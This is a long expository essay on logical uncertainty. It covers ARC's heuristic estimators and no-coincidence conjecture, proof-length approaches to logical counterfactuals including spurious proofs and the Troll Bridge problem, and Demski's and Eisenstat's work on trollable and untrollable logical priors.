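Christiano, Neyman and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that hopes to use such estimates to explain how neural networks behave. They wanted to make this kind of reasoning as exact as proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a supposed proof of a statement. A heuristic estimator would take a formula for a number, along with arguments it doesn't have to find itself, and return its best estimate of the number in light of those arguments. If the formula equals 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate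 is a probability.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no specific information, an estimator should value each digit at 4.5, which gives 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true sum of 78.

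The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- The estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- If someone can prove that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps its estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
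- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate for X × Y is the product of their estimates.

The list doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is impossible. Nine of the twenty digits are above 4.5, and they add up to 60. Someone who showed the estimator only the proofs of those nine digits would move its estimate from 90 to 109.5, further from 78, although each proof is correct.

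Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Then exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint rule gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2.

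Another candidate works on circuits, which compute an output from input bits by applying simple operations such as "and" and "or" in sequence. It treats the inputs to every operation as independent. For one small circuit with random inputs, it gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1, but the true probability is 16/64. Two of the operations share an input, so their results are strongly correlated. This candidate takes no arguments, so its estimate can't be corrected by pointing out the correlation.

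A more sophisticated candidate works on circuits that add and multiply random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It tracks the covariance of every pair of quantities, which measures how much they vary together. This corrects many errors, but n quantities have about n²/2 pairs. To save time, an argument could list the pairs worth tracking and the estimator could treat the rest as independent, but this can produce impossible estimates. Suppose a, b and c are all copies of the same input z. Then a − b + c equals z, whose square averages 1. If the list includes a with b and b with c but omits a with c, the estimated average square is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Adding the missing pair corrects this case, but Christiano and colleagues had not found a version that avoids negative averages for squares in general.

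Logical inductors don't fill the gap either. The 2022 paper points out that they wouldn't change their probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone presented the argument above. They could learn to trust such arguments from a record of good predictions, as they learn frequencies in pseudorandom sequences, but this wouldn't explain which arguments deserve trust.

### Errors an estimator cannot predict

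The 2024 paper adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it sees the proof about √101, its estimate of what it will say afterwards should be 90. If it expected to say 91, it should say 91 already. In general, if Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set contained in it, the requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate for Y given the arguments in Π.

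This is hard to use as a test. An estimator could pass by treating questions about its own output as a special case, and it is difficult to work out what a complicated program would output about itself. The paper therefore also considers a more objective requirement, that the errors average zero over a known distribution of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. It proves that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard for one natural problem, the average product of correlated normal variables. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method.

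The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on a narrower problem. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the goal for 2025 as understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

An agent that assumes independence relies on there being an explanation whenever the assumption fails badly. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, uses this idea to explain why mathematicians are confident that π is normal. He argues that any bias in its digits would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. He calls the general idea the no-coincidence principle and limits it to sufficiently natural statements.

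If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, we would expect the excess to continue by ordinary induction, but by Gowers's principle we would expect only that it has a reason. The reason might also explain why a pattern stops. For example, e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.999999999999250…, with twelve 9s after the decimal point. It equals a series that starts with 640320³ + 744 and continues with very small terms, which explains both why it is so close to a whole number and why it isn't one.

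*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every operation in such a circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For a circuit without any special structure, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 20, there are about a trillion such inputs, each with a chance of about one in a million. The expected number of failures is about a million, and the chance of none is about 10^(−455,000).

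Some circuits nevertheless have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason that a program can check. More exactly, it says that there is a checking program V with these properties:

- V takes a reversible circuit and a string of advice, and runs in polynomial time.
- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
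- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. The first n bits then make no difference to whether the output ends in zeros, so there are effectively only 2ⁿ chances of failure, and the probability of property P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V can't distinguish the circuits of this kind that have the property from those that don't, so it has to accept all of them.

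This tolerance is why the conjecture uses the figure 99%. If a circuit lacks property P, an input on which it fails is a short certificate of that. If V accepted exactly the circuits with property P, those circuits would have short certificates too, which would imply NP = coNP. Most computer scientists and the researchers at ARC believe that these two classes of problems are different.

Earlier versions of the conjecture turned out to be too easy. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. Another concerned random networks with far too many triangles. With 10,000 points in each of three groups and a 1% chance of a link between any two points in different groups, one expects about a million triangles, and well over ten million would be thousands of standard deviations above that. In the discussion under *A computational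 no-coincidence principle*, a member of the group reports that they proved this version with a linear-time checker but found the setting too simple to be interesting.

### Evidence so far

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post from March 2025, shows that under an extra assumption the 99% can be raised as close to 100% as one likes, counting only circuits without property P, though the checker may become much slower. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but notes that a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, even if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because they can't rule out that some circuit has property P by luck.

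The direct evidence is limited. Neyman reports that when the group generated small random circuits with property P, each had an obvious structure that explained it, but he adds that this leaves open what happens with large circuits. Mathematicians have also found explanations for other patterns. In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. We would expect the two remainders to balance if we counted primes together with their powers. Since the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, the primes themselves have to lean towards 3 to compensate. This explanation is convincing, although the known proofs of the bias depend on unproved hypotheses.

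Christiano and colleagues also sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They were judging their own arguments, and they warn against taking the figure too seriously. The sample also favors regularities that mathematicians found interesting, so it is weak evidence about other regularities.

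### Where length comes in

The claim is that a sufficiently surprising regularity has a reason that a program can check quickly. A long statement can have such a reason as easily as a short one, so the claim doesn't imply that short statements are more likely to be true. Length still matters because it limits how many similar statements there are, and so how many coincidences one should expect.

In Hilton's example, there are 1,024 ten-bit statements, each with a 1% chance of being true. About ten will be true by luck, and these need no explanation. Suppose instead that independence gives a 30-bit statement a probability of 10⁻¹² and it turns out to be true. There are only about a billion statements of that length, so the chance that any with such a low probability would be true by luck is at most about one in a thousand. This makes it worth looking for a reason. A 100-bit statement with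 the same probability is much less remarkable, because there are about 10³⁰ statements of that length.

By this measure, property P is surprising enough. For n = 20, Neyman's suggested way of drawing random circuits can produce fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, and each has a probability of 10^(−455,000) of satisfying P, so we wouldn't expect even one to satisfy it by chance.

The 2022 paper uses the same counting to set a minimum probability. Once a good estimator has been given every relevant argument, it should assign each true statement of k bits a probability above roughly a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise, more true statements would have very low probabilities than we would expect by chance. This minimum resembles the floor in Demski's prior, but it doesn't favor short statements. It rules out near-certainty that a short true statement is false, but it allows a probability of 1/2 for both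 a 30-bit statement and a 300-bit statement.

### Regularities without a short reason

Not everyone accepts that surprising facts must have reasons. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls this an unproved and unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. A critic in the discussion of Neyman's post argues that it is almost certainly false. Some patterns hold for an enormous number of cases before breaking, and some theorems have only astronomically long proofs, so it would itself be a coincidence if the two never occurred together.

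Hilton and Neyman's side replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposes on the website Edge that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that this is true but has no proof. The digits of large powers of two seem to follow no pattern, and there are at most two powers of five with any given number of digits, so the chance of a match falls about tenfold with each extra digit. The chance of any match among all powers of two with more than 100 digits is below 10⁻⁹⁹. This is a short and persuasive reason to believe the statement, even if no proof exists.

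The critic still objected that any system for checking informal reasons would have blind spots, and that most mathematical truths are just how a computation happens to turn out. His example is an arbitrary cellular automaton, a simple rule applied repeatedly to a row of cells, which takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps. A counting argument explains this particular example, because there are 2^15,000 descriptions of that length and many will behave this way by luck.

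Consistency is a harder case, and Christiano and colleagues call it the best candidate for a counterexample. There are infinitely many possible proofs from the axioms of set theory. If each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would, so the default estimate is that the axioms are inconsistent. Mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent because they can picture a universe of sets, built up in stages, in which the axioms hold. Christiano and colleagues can't say whether a heuristic estimator should count this as a reason.

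The circuit conjecture avoids this difficulty, but in a way that makes it less informative. For example, a circuit might flip its last n bits unless its first n bits, which it never changes, encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. This circuit has property P exactly if no such proof of that length exists. V can accept it without determining whether one exists, because V can accept every circuit that visibly leaves some bits alone and flips others under a condition. Very few random circuits look like that. V might then satisfy the conjecture without detecting anything we would call an explanation. Neyman acknowledges a risk of this kind, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

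## Weighting logical dependence by the length of its proof

To make a decision, an agent has to compare what each option would lead to, so it can't assume that its choice and the outcome are independent. If the agent is itself a program, how the outcome depends on its choice is a question about logical facts. Let A be the agent's program, which returns 1 to take a five-dollar bill and 2 to take a ten-dollar bill. Let U be a program that describes the situation by running A and returning the number of dollars the agent gets. The agent knows the code of both programs, so it could in principle compute what each returns.

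Suppose A in fact returns 1. "If A returned 2, U would return 10" is then a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would hold if a logical fact were different. The obvious translation into Peano arithmetic, "if A returns 2, then U returns 10", doesn't capture this claim, because an "if" statement in arithmetic is true whenever its first part is false. Peano arithmetic can prove that A doesn't return 2 by tracing A's run, so it also proves "if A returns 2, then U returns 0" and "if A returns 2, then U returns a million". The agent therefore can't learn what a rejected option would have led to just by checking what is provable.

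### Natural and spurious proofs

In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) divides these proofs into natural and spurious ones. A natural proof of "if A returns 2, then U returns 10" assumes that A returns 2 and derives the result from U's code, without using A's code. A spurious proof first establishes that A returns 1, which contradicts the assumption that A returns 2, so any conclusion follows. The natural proof seems more relevant because it would work the same way for any agent in A's place.

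Spurious proofs might look harmless, since they seem to depend on a choice the agent has already made. However, an agent can make a bad choice because of a spurious proof, and the choice then makes the proof's conclusion true. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gives a worked case. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of proposals for how such agents should choose.) Let X be the statement "if A returns 1, U returns 5, and if A doesn't return 1, U returns at most 5". A program Q searches for a proof of X and passes it to A, which checks the proof and takes the action it recommends. The argument then runs as follows:

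1. Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it, and A returns 1.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A did return 1.
3. So if X is provable, X is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument itself.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

So X has a proof, Q finds it, and the agent takes five dollars when it could have had ten. Every step is valid, so the agent can't tell by checking the proof that Q is rigged to search only for this proof and skip natural ones.

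### Sampling random proofs

The workshop participants wanted a definition of logical counterfactuals that would exclude such results. They first tried rating each complete theory by the fraction of simple consistency checks it passes. A statement A would then counterfactually imply B if the highest-rated theory containing A also contained B. This fails because adding either "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation to the axioms gives a theory that passes every check. Both the statement and its negation would therefore count as consequences of the axioms.

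Natural proofs don't have to simulate the agent, so Slepnev and Christiano tried weighting proofs by length. A program draws proofs at random, favoring short ones, and discards the invalid ones. Each valid proof of "if X, then Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. To find what U would return if A returned 1, the program keeps only the arrows that start at "A returns 1" and end at a statement of the form "U returns u". The probability of each value u is its share of these arrows.

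Suppose the agent takes the ten dollars and asks what the five-dollar bill would have been worth. The shortest proof that U would return 5 has 100 bits, and the shortest proof that it would return 0 has 110 bits. If we count only these two proofs and weight each by 2^(−length), the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of 5, which gives 5 a share of about 0.999 and 0 a share of about 0.001. The shares of all values add up to 1 because each arrow that the program keeps ends at exactly one value. The shares depend only on differences in length, so they would stay the same if a more complicated U made both proofs 1,000 bits longer.

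The answer is always right for the option the agent actually takes. Suppose A returns 2 and U returns 10. Then "if A returns 2, then U returns 0" is false, and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove false statements if its axioms are true. So every arrow from "A returns 2" to a value of U ends at 10, which gets a share of 1.

Spurious proofs therefore affect only rejected options. If an agent acts on the shares, these proofs can make a good option look bad, but they can't make a bad option look good. Short spurious proofs can't give the five-dollar bill a value of a thousand dollars, because the agent would then take it and get five, and the proofs would have proved something false. But they can give the ten-dollar bill a value of zero, because the agent then rejects it and nothing contradicts them.

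Proof length also handles "and" and "or" better than statement length does. Suppose B has a 100-bit proof, C has a 110-bit proof, and each extra step takes 10 bits. "B or C" can be proved in 110 bits by proving B and adding a step. "B and C" needs both proofs and a step, which take 220 bits, so "B or C" gets 2¹¹⁰ times as much weight. However, B gets 1,024 times as much weight as "B or C", even though B implies it. The shares behave like probabilities only on a list of statements that exclude each other, such as the possible values of U.

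According to the workshop notes, an agent can estimate the shares as accurately as it likes by sampling finitely many proofs. But if each bit is a coin flip, a particular 100-bit proof comes up only about once in 10³⁰ draws, and most formal proofs are far longer. The notes also extend the method to inconsistent theories, for bets on unknown digits of π.

### How much depends on the proof system

A small change of notation can reverse the odds. If it adds 20 bits to the proof that the five-dollar bill is worth $5, that proof has 120 bits and the spurious one still has 110. The odds are now 1,024 to 1 in favor of the bill being worth nothing, but the agent still prefers the ten-dollar bill. If instead the proof that the ten-dollar bill is worth $10 has 120 bits and a spurious proof that it is worth nothing has 110, the agent values the ten-dollar bill at about one cent and takes the five. If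 a different notation made the $10 proof 20 bits shorter, the agent would take the ten, and the spurious proof couldn't exist.

The weights also depend on the choice of axioms. Suppose the agent takes five dollars and someone adds the true statement "A returns 1" to the axioms. Peano arithmetic already proves this statement, so adding it yields no new theorems. But "if A returns 2, then U returns u" now has a proof of a few lines for every u, because a spurious proof no longer has to trace A's run. If u occurs once in each proof, the value 0 gets 15/16 of the weight of these proofs only because of how numerals are written, as with the digit 1 for the googolth prime.

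No constant limits how much a change of proof system can lengthen or shorten proofs, unlike with Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers in automated theorem proving have a related problem when they compare proofs. *No Counting*, from the TPTP project, which collects test problems for theorem provers, warns that the number of steps in a proof is easy to raise or lower, so ranking proofs by step count isn't always meaningful.

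A less sensitive measure uses the ratio of the proof lengths instead of exponential weights. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes one such proposal, from a later workshop. A statement's value is the length of the shortest proof of its negation, divided by the combined length of that proof and the shortest proof of the statement. If the statement's proof is 100 bits long and its negation's is 110, the value is 110/210, or 0.52. Adding 20 bits to the statement's proof lowers the value only to 110/230, or 0.48. A statement gets a value near 1 only if its proof is many times shorter than its negation's.

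### When the shorter proof is the wrong one

Even with a fixed notation, a short proof is not always a natural one. cousin_it suggests changing U so that it runs a long, complicated computation before returning 10. A natural proof that the ten-dollar bill is worth $10 now has to cover that computation. If it takes a million steps and has no shortcut, the proof will have more than a million bits. The spurious proof of X can ignore this part of U, so its length stays about the same. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs might then take the five dollars without anyone having rigged its search. (If U returned 0 after the long computation, the spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.)

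The agent can protect itself against the simplest spurious proofs by limiting the length of the proofs it searches. If it reads every proof of up to a million bits, its run takes more than a million steps, so a proof that traces the run will be too long for it to find. But Löb's theorem gives proofs about the agent that don't trace its run.

Garrabrant later proposed a more cautious version of the idea. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ. The workshop participants nicknamed this the "trolljecture" because it looked false but they struggled to find a counterexample. Sam Eisenstat then found one, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a simplified version of it.

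In this example, action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 pays $10, and takes action 2 if it doesn't. Almost all mathematicians believe Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay $10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that it would pay nothing:

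1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets more than nothing. Peano arithmetic is then consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only after finding a proof that it pays $10, so Peano arithmetic proves that it pays $10. It also proves that the agent takes action 1, because the record of the search is itself a proof.
3. Together, these imply that the agent gets $10, which happens only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. So Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
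4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that, which contradicts the first step.

The agent takes action 2 and gets $5. If its search has no limit, Peano arithmetic has no proof that action 1 pays $10, so all the random arrows from "the agent takes action 1" to a payoff end at $0, however proofs are weighted by length. If the search has a limit of n bits, proofs of both payoffs exist. The length of the proof that action 1 pays $0 grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that it pays $10 must be longer than n bits, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. If the limit is a million bits and the proof of $0 has 10,000, comparing only the shortest proofs gives odds of more than 2^990,000 to 1 in favor of $0.

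The second step causes the trouble, because it infers from the agent's action that its search must have succeeded. The presentation of the counterexample describes this as reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Someone who sees a barometer fall can infer that the weather is changing, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Statisticians model an intervention like this by cutting the links between a variable and its causes before working out the effects. Nobody has a comparable method for cutting the links between mathematical facts.

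The ratio of proof lengths was meant to repair the conjecture. In Eisenstat's example, one adds two assumptions to Peano arithmetic: that it is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These contradict each other, but finding the contradiction requires Gödel's theorem. The proof from them that action 1 pays $10 is short, since it only requires reading U's code, and the proof that it pays something else is longer. The $10 payoff therefore gets a value near 1, as it should. According to a note at the top of the proposal, however, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

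Another limitation is that the ratio can't be very close to 0 or 1 if the assumptions lead to a contradiction within 100 bits, because every statement then has a proof of little more than 100 bits. According to the proposal, this may be an advantage, because mathematicians can say more about a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false than about one where an obvious sum is false. But before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned sensibly about sets from axioms that quickly lead to a contradiction, and the ratio doesn't capture this.

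*Counterfactual Induction* describes an attempt to build proof length into a logical inductor's market. Part of the motivation is that a logical inductor's conditional probabilities are unreliable when the condition is very unlikely, because traders can manipulate them cheaply. But the values that come from proof lengths can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every group of one, two or three of them has a value of about 1/2. There are four groups of three, and each event is in three of them, so the groups' probabilities must add up to 3, but their values add up to only about 2. A trader who sold one share of each group at its probability would take in $3 and owe about $2. The system therefore lets the value of "one of these events happens" be less than the sum of the values of the separate events.

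One could also get counterfactuals by looking only at those of Demski's random theories that contain φ. *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* argues informally that this would often agree with proof length. If "if φ, then ψ" has a simple proof and ψ is complicated, the process will probably draw the axioms for that proof before it reaches ψ, and ψ then follows. But this doesn't avoid the problem in Eisenstat's example. With an unlimited search, Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields nothing but doesn't rule out that the agent takes it. Any coherent prior that gives the axioms probability 1 and action 1 a positive probability must therefore give probability 1 to the agent getting nothing, conditional on action 1.

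### The Troll Bridge problem

Eisenstat also worked out the results behind the problem in Demski's *Troll Bridge*. The problem was originally devised as an argument against counterfactuals based on proof length. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, which in the first version means crossing when Peano arithmetic, the agent's own logic, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if it can't prove any payoff.

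Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that crossing is worth −10, but the agent crosses anyway. Its code implies that it found a proof that crossing is worth more. Peano arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But the record of its run proves that it does, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if "crossing is worth −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, this statement is provable, so the agent stays.

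Staying is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove its own logic consistent. Demski is troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. In a second version, this certainty also leads to a bad decision. Here the agent uses probabilities, gives probability 0 to anything it can refute, and maximizes its expected payoff. It also follows the chicken rule, under which it takes any action that it gives probability 0. Without the rule, an agent that proved it wouldn't take an action could accept any absurd claim about the action's consequences. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

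If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected value of 9.8. But the same argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing is worth −10. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, although a 1% chance of getting across safely would be worth 0.1. Demski says that an agent based on logical induction, which sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens, might cross successfully for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. He doesn't give the details.

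Several readers defended the agent. One argued that it would cross only if it had proved crossing safe, that this would amount to proving its own consistency, and that only an inconsistent agent could do so. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger leads to checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players risk their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be a mistake. After a long exchange, Demski accepted that this reasoning can be sensible if the player already has some other reason to think the move is a sign of bad play. He still rejects it when the only evidence against the move is that the player would play badly after making it. He was willing to concede that the agent in the first version might be reasonable, but not the one that uses probabilities. I think this distinction is right, because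 the second agent could accept some risk but never weighs it.

Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct for an observer. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent should consider only the effects of crossing. Demski agreed, but this again requires a way to separate the effects of crossing from its other logical consequences.

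Another objection was that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, because the original proof fails if the agent crosses whenever it proves nothing. Demski replied that one can change the troll to blow up the bridge in that case too, though he hadn't checked the new proof in detail. He added that it would be worrying if an agent's reasoning made sense only with the right default action.

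Limiting an agent's computing time may not help. An agent that hasn't found the proof can still cross, but the proof is short, and Demski expects a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches to apply to such agents under some extra assumptions. A reader proposed letting the agent stop thinking when further thought looks harmful. Demski objected that the agent might find the proof before it had thought long enough to make that decision well.

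An agent could also respond less strongly to proofs. For example, a market that limits how much traders can bet might keep a low price on "crossing is worth −10" even after a proof appears. The agent would then cross despite the proof, so it would no longer follow that the statement is true if provable, and Löb's theorem wouldn't apply. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this unprincipled, because making the agent's beliefs follow logic more closely would make its decisions worse.

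He prefers to keep two estimates for each action. The conditional estimate is the payoff the agent expects given that it takes the action, and it agrees with every proof. The counterfactual estimate is the one the agent acts on. He argues that the two should agree in situations the agent really faces, because otherwise someone could exploit the difference with bets, but that they can differ inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose both estimates for crossing are 10. If we imagine a proof that crossing is worth −10, the conditional estimate falls but the counterfactual one can stay at 10, so the agent still crosses and gets 10. Because the imagined proof doesn't lead to a payoff of −10, Löb's theorem can't be used to derive it. The proof then doesn't exist, and the conditional estimate can stay at 10 too.

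Demski admits that he hasn't constructed such an agent. In his proposal, the agent would learn its counterfactual estimates by taking actions and seeing what happens, and proof length would play no part in them.

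## Changing a logical prior as proofs and results come in

When an agent finds a proof, the standard way to revise its other probabilities is to condition on the theorem. The agent removes the cases that the theorem excludes and rescales the rest. When the robot that reasoned about A, B and C did this, two correct theorems lowered its probability for a true statement before a third partly reversed the drop. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows that, for any prior that a program can compute, a "troll" who chooses which true theorems to show the agent can push its probabilities up and down forever.

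### How true theorems can mislead

The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, uses implications. Let A be "the googolth prime ends in 7", to which the agent gives probability 1/4. Let t be a theorem whose proof the agent hasn't seen, and suppose the agent gives t probability 1/2 if A is true. Its probability is then divided as follows:

- A and t are both true: 1/8
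- A is true and t is false: 1/8
- A is false: 3/4

Since t is a theorem, "A implies t" is a theorem too, and the troll shows the agent a proof of it. This rules out only the case where A is true and t is false. The probability of A falls to (1/8)/(7/8), or 1/7, and its odds fall from 1 : 3 to 1 : 6. After ten such theorems, the odds are 1 : 3,072, a probability of about 0.0003.

To raise the probability of A again, the troll uses refutable statements. If c is refutable, "c implies A" is a theorem, and it rules out the cases in which c is true and A is false. If the agent gave c probability 1/2 when A is false, learning this theorem doubles the odds of A. Twenty such theorems, none of which has anything to do with primes, raise the odds from 1 : 3,072 to 1,024 : 3, a probability of 0.997.

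Mathematicians reason in a similar way about the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Someone who finds this hard to believe may lose some confidence in the axiom after seeing the proof.

The troll never runs out of suitable theorems. Suppose that, given A, the agent gave every theorem a probability above 1/2. It would then give every refutable statement a probability below 1/2, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A program could use these probabilities to sort provable statements from refutable ones, always giving an answer, and no program can do that. After each update the agent still has a computable prior, so the same argument supplies the next theorem. (It also assumes that the agent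 gives no theorem probability 0, because it couldn't condition on one that it did.)

The troll can make the agent almost certain of the wrong digit of the googolth prime before anyone has computed that prime, which is when the agent needs the probability. The troll is therefore a problem even if beliefs about sentences the axioms leave open don't matter much and computation eventually settles the others.

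Demski worries less about hostile strangers than about the agent's own proof search, which might find theorems in an equally misleading order. His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, shows that an order can mislead the agent without being cleverly chosen. Let A be a sentence the axioms leave open, and let the troll go through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., showing the agent "A implies y₁", "A implies y₂" and so on. Each step multiplies the odds of A by the probability the agent had assigned to that implication conditional on A. If that probability is 0.99 each time, the odds fall by a factor of about 150 after 500 theorems.

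The odds fall to zero even if the agent has far more computing power than the troll and can easily guess what it will show next. Suppose the agent gave the n-th implication a probability of 1 − 1/n², starting from n = 2. The odds would then never fall below half their original value, but the agent would be giving a positive probability to A and all the theorems together. A program making random draws could then print a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic with positive probability, which is impossible. The agent avoids the loss only if it has already proved the theorems itself, and then the order of its own search matters.

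Giving up conditioning would avoid the problem, but Demski wanted an agent to respond to each proof in a way that its earlier self would have endorsed, since an agent that responds otherwise has a reason to modify itself. He therefore also tried conditioning on "t has a proof" instead of on t. But a troll can still change the probability of any sentence that the agent gives some chance of being provable and some chance of being refutable. Demski later questioned several of the assumptions behind this version in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*.

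### Eisenstat's prior

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the agent goes wrong by ignoring where its theorems come from. If a person picks balls out of a pit and shows only blue ones, an observer who knows this learns little about the other colors. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a prior that accounts for the source and whose probabilities no troll can push without limit.

Eisenstat keeps Demski's random draw of sentences but checks only for contradictions that a truth table can find. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Eisenstat's new idea of treating the sequence of draws as the sequence of theorems that the agent will see. When the agent sees its fifth theorem, S, it conditions on "the fifth draw was S", not just on S. Its probability for a sentence A is then the chance that the process, continuing from there, settles A as true.

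A small case shows the difference. Suppose A and t are unrelated and start at 1/2, each sentence is as long as its negation, and nothing else bears on either of them. The agent then sees a proof of "A implies t". Conditioning on the implication alone lowers A to 1/3. In Eisenstat's version, the process goes on to draw from A, t and their negations:

- If it draws A first, A is true.
- If it draws "not A" or "not t" first, A is false.
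- If it draws t first, the implication has no further effect, and A has probability 1/2.

If A, t and their negations are all equally long, A gets probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 0.375. If t is ten bits longer than A, the process is 1,024 times as likely to draw A as "not t" on each draw, and A's probability falls only to 0.4998. The troll then needs about a thousand such implications to bring it down to 1/3.

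As long as no truth table refutes A from the theorems seen so far, the process could draw A next, so A's probability never falls below its length weight, µ(A). The same reasoning applied to not A shows that A's probability is at most 1 − µ(not A). The probability of a 52-bit sentence therefore stays above 2⁻⁵², about one in 4.5 quadrillion, until the sentence is refuted.

Unlike Demski's prior, this one is computable to any desired accuracy. A program can always use a truth table to check a finite list for contradictions, and the chance that the process has reached neither A nor "not A" after N draws is at most (1 − µ(A) − µ(not A))ᴺ. The program can therefore calculate in advance how many draws it needs to consider.

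The probabilities also converge as the agent sees more theorems, and the limit doesn't depend on their order. For any open sentence A, some finite set of sentences is large enough that the process will almost certainly reach A or "not A" before it draws an undecided sentence from outside the set. Eventually, the agent has seen every relation among the sentences in the set that it will ever see. After that, a new theorem connecting A to something outside the set barely changes A's probability. If the agent eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a coherent prior over that theory.

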